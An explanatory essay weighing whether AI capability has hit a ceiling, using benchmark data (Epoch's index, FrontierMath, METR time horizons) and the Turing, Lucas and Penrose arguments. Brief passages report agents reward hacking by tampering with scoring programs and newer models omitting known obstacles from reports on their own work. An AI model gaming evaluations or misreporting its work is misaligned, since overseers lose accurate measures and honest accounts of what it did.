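# Can AI become more capable than it is now? The case for a ceiling, and why people believe in one

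## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public argument about AI has been about large language models, which are neural networks that companies train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. These models improved fast, but some people now believe that AI has reached its limit and cannot become more capable than it is today. Capability here means what a system demonstrably does, regardless of whether it understands or is conscious.

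In August 2025, Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether AI at the time was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". Newport is a computer scientist at Georgetown University who also writes for *The New Yorker*. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two weeks earlier, and many people had expected a jump like those to GPT-3 and GPT-4. The new model was a little better at some things and worse at others, and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get an older model back.

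The title of Newport's piece leaves out the words "for a while", so it suggests a ceiling, but he was predicting a pause. In a radio interview the same month, WUSF's *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), he called a slowdown good news for anyone worried about the next five years, then added, "The farther future is a different question."

### How companies make and test a language model

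Newport's reasoning depends on how these models get their abilities. Almost all of them use the transformer, a neural network design introduced by Google researchers in 2017 that is very good at picking up patterns across long sequences of words. In pretraining, the main phase of training, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next gets a higher probability. After repeating this over an enormous amount of text, the network becomes good at continuing almost any text. To write an answer, it produces one piece, adds that to the text, and runs again.

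The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an article from the same August, compares the result to a humongous table of stimuli and responses. The comparison makes a ceiling look natural, since a table only returns what somebody put in it, but it can't be literally right. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10^470 possible prompts a hundred pieces long, and no computer could store a row for each. The network has to compress its training text into patterns that also apply to prompts nobody has written before. How far those patterns extend is disputed, and the comparison doesn't help settle it.

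Post-training follows pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or give it problems in mathematics and programming, check its attempts automatically, and adjust the network to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He says that bigger pretraining runs stopped improving models as much some time after GPT-4, so the companies turned to post-training.

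One result of that shift was models that write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text before the final answer. Each run of the network does a limited amount of calculation, so writing out the steps lets the model do more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers got significant gains this way, especially in mathematics, coding and science.

Researchers measure AI capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a solution passes if it satisfies the software project's own tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a widely used subset that a strong model kept failing. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct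 solutions. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference answers, presumably because those answers were in their training data. Leaked answers raise scores, while flawed problems lower them and can make scores level off as if AI had reached a ceiling.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The Edinburgh article reports a score of 42% for GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports 35% for GPT-5.2, a later model. The higher score probably comes from a model with search and code tools and the lower one from a model without them. A chart of the two scores would show a decline, even though OpenAI's later model is unlikely to be that much worse.

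### Five claims that sound alike

The strict ceiling claim is that no future AI system can be more capable than the best one that exists now. No named researcher seems to defend it, but researchers do defend a few weaker claims that are easy to mistake for the strict one.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest in tone to this claim. They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full breadth of human intelligence, is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems like human beings. This is a permanent-gap claim, which says that there is some human ability no machine can ever match. They call it "modal and universal", and write that flawed benchmarks don't vindicate it, since a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. They also grant that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.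 Their position is compatible with machines improving for another century, as long as they stay short of general intelligence.

The best-known sceptics mostly make a method-limit claim, that current methods, chiefly large language models, cannot reach human-level generality. Sarma and colleagues place Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus in this group, in a text that language models drafted and researchers at the RAND Corporation checked. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text prediction will never reach that level, and has proposed a different design that he thinks might. He does not think AI has stopped advancing, since in 2024 he guessed that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. Brian Basgen, a technology executive at Emerson College, also distinguishes the limits of language models from the limits of AI. In EDUCAUSE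 Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), he writes that language models are one branch of AI and may be "the current plateau along a longer ascent".

A method-limit claim also has to specify what counts as the method, though. It is debatable whether a language model with a calculator, a search engine and a memory is still just a language model. If a defender reclassifies every success as "more than a language model", no result could disprove the claim, and it is no longer a claim about the world.

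Newport makes a slowdown claim, that progress will slow or stall for a time for practical reasons. People often combine it with the method-limit claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who expect slower progress because they think AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. But one can hold either claim without the other. Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes a slowdown as one of two futures he takes seriously, in which language models improve for another year or two and then stop improving, perhaps because data, computing power or funding runs short. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, told *The Guardian* that hitting a wall is "a clear possibility". Bengio went on to call a stall "a minority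 scenario".

Another view is that AI may well get better but that it won't matter much. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, describes a programmer who asked a leading model to fix a small display bug. The model built an entire framework for running the program and taking screenshots, at great expense, to produce a two-line change. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with decent tools would have done better, and doubts that most users need a system that can settle open problems in mathematics for requests such as a taco recipe. He accepts that recent progress makes superhuman performance at computer work look possible, but questions whether the gains justify the cost. The economic sceptics in Sarma and colleagues' scheme, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a different claim. They expect even very capable AI to spread slowly through the economy.

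| Claim | What would refute it | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ceiling: no future AI system can be more capable than the best one existing now | One more capable system | No named researcher, as far as the published debate shows |
| Permanent gap: no machine can ever match some human ability | A machine that matches the ability in question | Landgrebe and Smith |
| Method limit: current methods, chiefly large language models, cannot reach human-level generality | A system built by those methods that reaches it | LeCun and Marcus; Basgen, in EDUCAUSE Review, as a possibility |
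| Slowdown: progress will slow or stall for a time | Gains at the old rate throughout the stated period | Newport |
| Little value: better AI will matter little | Widespread uses that are worth the cost and that older models cannot serve | Raffel, for many everyday tasks |

The strict claim implies most of the others. If nothing better can ever exist, progress has stopped for good, and machines will always do worse than people at the tasks where they do worse today. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that on a test of reading analogue clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for humans. Applied task by task, the strict claim means that no machine will ever close that gap, a prediction few people would make. The other claims don't imply the strict one, so evidence for a slowdown, or for a flaw in language models, does little to support it.

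### "Cannot" and "will not"

Raffel draws a comparison with aviation. In the 1960s Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 was more of a side project. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747 and fly no faster than sound, because supersonic flight is too expensive and too loud. In 1970 it would have been a decent forecast that passenger planes would not get faster, but the claim that they could not would have been false, no matter how many years passed without a supersonic fleet.

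Much of the evidence people offer for a ceiling in AI suggests that AI will not become more capable, rather than that it cannot. Investors may lose patience, or electricity may become too expensive. These are serious obstacles that can stop progress for a long time, but they limit what people choose to build or can afford. Showing that AI cannot improve requires a reason that would still hold if funding returned.

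### What would have to be true

The strict claim is that no system anyone builds after a given date, by any method and at any cost, will be more capable than the best system that exists on that date. A single more capable system would refute this, so proving it requires ruling out every way such a system could arise.

"More capable" is ambiguous, since a new model may get better at programming and worse at conversation. If a gain on any single task counts, the strict claim of a ceiling is refuted almost immediately. Requiring improvement on every task could let the claim stand indefinitely, even while AI transformed whole professions. A sensible middle reading is that AI becomes more capable when it improves across a broad range of tasks without comparable losses elsewhere. The gains needn't be large. Newport himself described the progress of 2025 as incremental, and incremental progress,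 if sustained across enough tasks, is enough to contradict a strict ceiling.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several limits on AI as part of a different question, which is where a process of AI improving AI would end. Intelligence itself is limited, because even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Matter and energy are limited too, since our solar system has only one star. Each type of hardware also has a limit, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The same is true of each type of algorithm, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. So some ceiling exists. The strict claim adds that AI has already reached it.

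Most arguments for a limit rule out one way of improving AI and leave the others open. Carlini mentions that transformers might have a hard limit, as an older technique called the support vector machine did, but researchers could then move to another design, as they did last time. Progress could also continue if budgets stopped growing. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. If that continued for two years, a fixed budget would do the work of one eight times as large. The trend may not continue, but the strict claim is true only if it stops now. Even if models stopped improving, a better harness around an old one would make a more capable system.

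A limit on one way of improving AI can be mistaken for a limit on AI itself. Stanford's AI100 project, which convenes a panel of experts every five years to assess the field, provides an example. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the panel sees scaling, the practice of adding ever more data and computing power, running short of good new data and becoming too expensive. Her headline describes scaling as "running out of road", but the panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

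### The moving "now"

The claim "AI cannot get better than it is now" refers to different systems depending on when someone makes it. In December 2022 it referred to the first ChatGPT, and it was false within months, because GPT-4 was by Newport's own account a large advance on what came before. In August 2025 it referred to GPT-5, and by that November, Landymore notes, Google's Gemini 3 had restored some of the industry's confidence. In late 2026 it refers to a different set of systems again.

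When someone makes this claim, no better system exists, because "the best system existing now" means the best one there is. A person can therefore repeat the claim every year and be wrong every year without ever facing a counterexample at the time. The AI100 panel, by contrast, expected its own assessment to be "out of date by the time you read it". Still, the failure of the 2022 version of the claim doesn't prove the 2026 version false, since that version is about different systems and needs its own test.

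The claim can be tested this way only if it includes a date. Someone who said in August 2024 that AI had peaked at olympiad mathematics would have been proved wrong within a year. The best AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was then 28 points, a silver-medal score, and in 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. A claim about AI in general has to name several benchmarks, in case one turns out to be broken or already close to its maximum, and specify the harness and the spending allowed. It should also compare only released systems, because companies hold some models back and outsiders can't test those. For example, one could claim that no system released before 2029 will beat the best system available in November 2026 on most of ten named tests, under the same conditions. By 2029 we would know whether that was true, but even if it was, it would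 confirm only a pause of a little over two years.

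## Has AI improved since people first said it had stopped improving?

Some well-known claims that AI was running out of room to improve are now old enough to check. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. The essay is much milder than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning, the practice of training large neural networks on large amounts of data, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

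One of Marcus's reasons was a test in which he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Another was that researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had tried even larger models, and the benefits of size had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software, which he expected to take AI further. His essay claimed a limit to one method, though it also suggested a slowdown. He later told Communications of the ACM that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI".

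More doubts followed in late 2024, when reports spread that the biggest pretraining runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. Newport went further and concluded that post-training would improve scores on specific kinds of task without producing the large practical leaps of earlier years.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" and told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were a lot more useful than the 2024 ones.

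None of these people, including Newport, said that AI could not improve. But anyone who believes it can't would probably point to the same three moments, and it's possible to check whether AI stopped improving at any of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models across several years is awkward, because models reach the top of one benchmark and researchers move on to a harder one. Epoch AI tries to get round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's capability to its expected score. In its simplest form the curve is

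expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Many models have taken some of the same tests, so the fit can place all of them on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

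The table gives selected scores from Epoch AI's series. The last one is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also at Epoch.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
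| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none (fixed point of the scale) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | not stated |

The series starts in 2023, so it has no score for the models Marcus was writing about. GPT-3.5, which is newer than those, scores between 113 and 118 depending on the version. GPT-4, released a year after his essay, scored 126, and the best score has risen another 40 points since.

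Marcus's claims about trustworthiness were better supported. An index of capability doesn't measure trustworthiness, and a model can become less candid as it becomes more capable. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's admission that its newest models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

The best score in the table barely changed in the first year. It rose by 0.3 points in the eleven months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, far less than the measurement error. In February 2024 there was a decent case that AI had stopped improving, but it no longer held by the end of the year.

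The late-2024 doubts hold up best. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, meaning its developers had not trained it to work through problems in a long chain of thought. It scored five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. Epoch AI puts the pace for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, against 14 points a year for the overall frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. People who said that the old training method was giving smaller returns were probably right, but AI as a whole improved faster because the companies had found another method. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024 and estimates that the best score has grown 90% faster since then.

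People who found the jump to GPT-5 small were right as well. OpenAI's o3-pro, released two months earlier, had scored 147.5, with an interval that reaches above 150. The next record, in October 2025, was only 0.3 points higher. But from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose 16 points in thirteen months, or about 15 points a year, compared with about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This measure shows neither the pause that Newport expected nor a stop.

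The intervals also explain why a single release is a poor guide to whether AI is improving. The ranges for Claude Fable 5 and the previous top model, GPT-5.5 Pro, overlap almost entirely, so the ECI alone can't show with confidence which is better. The difference between top scores a year apart is well outside the margin of error. Editions of the index differ slightly (Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162, while Epoch's trend table has 161.1), but not by enough to change this.

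Progress has been uneven across subjects. GPT-6 Astra has the record in mathematics, with 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics benchmarks. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 167.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The steepest rise on a single test is in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of hard, mostly unpublished problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. OpenAI claims 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. That is the developer's own figure, but QbitAI gives 97.6% on Epoch's corrected problems.

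Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a second version in June 2026, so the early scores come from a partly faulty test and are harder to compare with later ones. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the best model in July 2025 had answered every faulty problem correctly but been marked wrong, its score would have been 47% instead of 5%. Even under this extremely generous assumption, the best score rose by about 50 percentage points in fourteen months. A test with a score of 98% also can't register much further improvement, so its line will be nearly flat from now on even if AI keeps improving.

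### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do over a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

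A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the agent is usually much faster. The agent doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A post from that month in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares this with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, xAI's Grok 4. So while many users were complaining, METR had measured a modest improvement. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, rose from 20 minutes to 25. One reader replied that they couldn't see any model reaching eight times that figure in 2025. None seems to have done so, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about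 four hours in early 2026, nearly ten times GPT-5's. That ratio is approximate because METR had revised its tasks in between.

By then the test was becoming too easy. METR (2026) reported in February that its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If METR had kept the old tasks, its chart might well have levelled off, and people would have taken that for a ceiling in AI.

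METR added longer tasks to its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months. If a working week is 40 hours, the 50% horizon (the human working time of tasks a model completes half the time) has grown about seventeenfold since GPT-5.

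In March 2026, METR found a statistical mistake, and fixing it lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Very long tasks are also scarce and expensive to time. Such problems matter for telling whether the horizon is 30 hours or 50. But the growth since August 2025 would disappear only if METR had overestimated the newer models' horizons by a factor of seventeen without doing the same for older ones.

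The same update also covers tasks on which models did poorly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid growth is on tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks.

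### Leaked answers, faulty problems and cheating

A sceptic may reply that the scores are unreliable. The best evidence for this is the audit of SWE-bench problems that Landgrebe and Smith describe, which found both faulty tests and models that had apparently seen the answers. This seriously weakens any argument for progress that relies on that benchmark alone.

Leaks are much harder to use as an explanation for the whole record. They would have to get worse with each generation of models, across most of Epoch's benchmarks, because a leak that affects every model equally doesn't produce a rising line. METR also keeps tasks private, and when it tests models through outside hosting companies, it uses only those that retain no data. Its January 2026 revision partly tested the objection. METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, increased the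 number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates moved "somewhat". If bad tasks had been producing the trend, removing them should have changed the estimates more.

Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, is a bigger worry for the newest figures. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, has people check the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores. This became difficult enough that METR described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. It would be sensible to ignore those figures. The earlier rise from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview and the FrontierMath result don't depend on them. November's results need the same scrutiny, since a longer task gives an agent more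 opportunities to cheat.

A subtler version of the objection is that companies train their models for the kinds of question that benchmarks contain. Even if no answers leaked, the models would then be less useful than their scores suggest, which was roughly Marcus's complaint in 2025. OpenAI has since published a test of everyday tasks, such as planning meals and finding a kindergarten. Users wrote both the tasks and the marking criteria. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* gives 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 80% for GPT-6 Astra. If that is accurate, the gains since GPT-5 extend well beyond mathematics and code. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so the result deserves less weight than METR's or Epoch's work.

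### Is it the model or the harness?

Some of the improvement comes from the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The specialised harness therefore accounts for 37 points of the higher score. METR's series has a milder form of this problem, because METR picks a suitable harness for each model and harnesses have improved.

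The objection is a good reason not to credit the whole gain to the neural network, but it doesn't support the strict ceiling claim, which covers whole systems and not just networks.

Another test measures the network almost by itself, by taking away its tools and chain of thought and requiring an immediate answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour under these conditions, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra got nearly everything in the test right. In an earlier study that used data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. So performance without tools or written reasoning has also improved, years sooner than the researchers predicted.

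### Results on real research work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI is about to improve itself explosively, raises the strongest objection to the size of the gain. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly data from January to July on how often its AI agents completed tasks that its own researchers had given them. In an essay that September, Naam read the trend as flat, even though benchmark scores were rising steeply over the same months.

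OpenAI's *Research acceleration* extended the data in November. It reports that success rates rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is still unimpressed by the newer numbers. He estimates an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents, after adjusting in their favour for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes for Google's. A common rule of thumb for converting ECI scores into time horizons gives figures 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or well-known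 forecasts implied. Naam could previously point to a flat trend, but his criticism now is that growth is slow.

The sixteen-minute figure can be consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's agents probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours. An employer who needs reliable work will care about the sixteen-minute figure, but the two-hour figure is more relevant to someone who can check the results and discard the failures.

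Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work arises because METR's professionals come to each task without background, like new hires. They take longer than someone who knows the project, which makes the horizons look longer than they would in an actual office. This effect alone would keep the gap about the same size, and the growth rates would match. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so real work must contain something else that agents are slower to learn. METR's results suggest that it may be judgement.

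*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, mentions OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The 46% figure understates the improvement if they handed over harder work, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the figures.

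Epoch's experience of testing AI on its own work is similar to Naam's reading. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees. This result shows only how good the models were at one moment, but it leaves plenty of room for improvement, which would be surprising if AI had reached its limit.

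Naam (2026) doesn't think AI has stopped improving. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". If he is right about AI's performance on real work, AI has still improved since 2025, but by much less than METR's chart suggests.

### Models that the public can't use

The evidence so far covers models that people outside the companies can use or test, apart from some of OpenAI's internal work. Companies also have unreleased models, which may be better. METR got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment's main conclusion, as Zvi summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with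 an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

That estimate is based partly on unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the latest internal models, he puts the speed-up at about 1.9 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 1.7.

METR's involvement makes this better evidence than a company announcement, but outsiders still can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help competitors. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 80% of it could be due to the use of AI in research. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration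 came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending explains a good deal of it. The cause hardly matters to the question of a ceiling, since AI has still improved even if higher spending is the reason.

If someone tries the best chatbot on sale and concludes that AI can't get any better, a superior model on a company's own computers proves them wrong, even if they have no way of knowing about it. That model doesn't disprove the strict claim that AI can't get better than the best system existing now, because unreleased systems count too. It only raises the level that a future system has to beat.

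OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns, but by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the newer model is its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI both set that threshold and judged that the model had met it.

Publicly released models are enough to settle the older claims that AI had stopped improving. They have beaten the best systems of March 2022, late 2024 and August 2025 by margins too large for the known faults in the tests to explain.

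## Do philosophical arguments show that machines must stay below humans?

A person could accept that AI has improved since 2022 and still think that the nature of machines limits how capable they can become. Philosophers made arguments of this kind long before there were chatbots to test, and if one of them is sound, rising benchmark scores don't refute it. To support the strict ceiling claim, though, an argument has to limit what machines can do, not just what they understand or feel. It also has to put the limit at the level of today's best system, since a higher limit would leave AI room to improve.

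### "You will never be able to make one to do X"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator asks questions and tries to tell a machine from a person. He also answered a series of objections. Several objectors had told him that machines would never do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream.

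Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that some disliked the idea of thinking machines. He thought people had seen only machines that were ugly, did one narrow job each and had very little storage, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

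Some items on the list are not capabilities, since a machine that can't enjoy strawberries may be no worse at any task. Each of the others needs its own argument for why machines can't do it, and "use words properly" already looks like a poor example of something they can't do.

The best-known objection of this type comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She said that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. As an argument against all machines, this becomes:

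1. A machine does only what its programmers order it to do.
2. Originating something means going beyond orders.
3. So no machine can originate anything.

The first premise is true only in a sense that doesn't support the conclusion. Programmers order a procedure, but they often don't know what it will produce. Turing said machines frequently surprised him, and he attributed the belief that they can't to the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Programmers know even less in advance about a trained network, because they specify how training adjusts it but don't write the resulting patterns themselves. If a model solves an unpublished mathematics problem and the answer hasn't leaked, nobody ordered that solution in Lovelace's sense.

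A critic can reply that the solution still grew out of human mathematics in the training text. Turing asked how a person could be sure that his original work wasn't "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If building on what one was taught rules out originality, people can't be original either.

Turing didn't think Lovelace had been unreasonable. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her time gave her no evidence of originality. But that doesn't show that no machine could have it, and neither does finding today's models unoriginal.

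### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, offered what Turing's objectors had not, a proof. It uses a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions together with rules for deriving further statements, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that amounts to this:

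G: "This system cannot prove this statement."

If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a mechanical job that arithmetic can express. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and G is true because it means only that the system can't prove it.

Lucas argues from this as follows:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, because it has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, and someone could write them all down.
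2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that this G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine as a new assumption, but the enlarged machine would have a new G. Lucas points out that this is true even of a machine that adds such statements automatically.

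The problem is in the third premise. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To assert G outright, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and people have no general method for establishing it from outside either. If a machine is complicated enough to reason like a mathematician, a person may have no idea whether it is consistent. The person can then establish only what the machine can also prove, that G is true if the machine is consistent.

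People may not be consistent themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans are inconsistent machines, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they assert and take back contradictions when they notice them. This shows only that people try to be consistent. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until mathematicians found contradictions in it. Turing had already noted that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits.

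The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in his book *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose (1996) restates the new version in a reply to critics. Reasoning in the first person, Penrose supposes that a system F contains every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use. I don't know whether I am F, but if I am, F must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Adding the assumption "I am F" gives a larger system, F′. If I am F, then F′ is sound too, so its Gödel statement is true and F′ can't prove it. But I have just worked this out from the assumption that I am F, and F′ was supposed to contain all such reasoning. I can therefore do something that F′ can't, so I am not F.

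In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers objected that nobody can know their own reasoning is sound without contradicting themselves. Penrose replied that the contradiction goes away if the argument covers only statements that a given computation never stops. Logicians commonly regard even this version as inconclusive.

If the argument did work, it would show that mathematicians don't use an algorithm that anyone could know to be sound. Nobody thinks a language model is such an algorithm, because it makes mistakes and no one can inspect its billions of internal numbers and certify that it would never assert a falsehood. Penrose admits that an algorithm too obscure for people to verify might match human mathematics. He finds this far-fetched, partly because natural selection did not favor advanced mathematical ability. Companies, however, do select for that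 ability when they train models on mathematics problems.

Gödel was more careful than either of them. According to the philosopher of mathematics Koellner, he claimed as a "mathematically established fact" only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. In the second case, people would have limits, as machines do.

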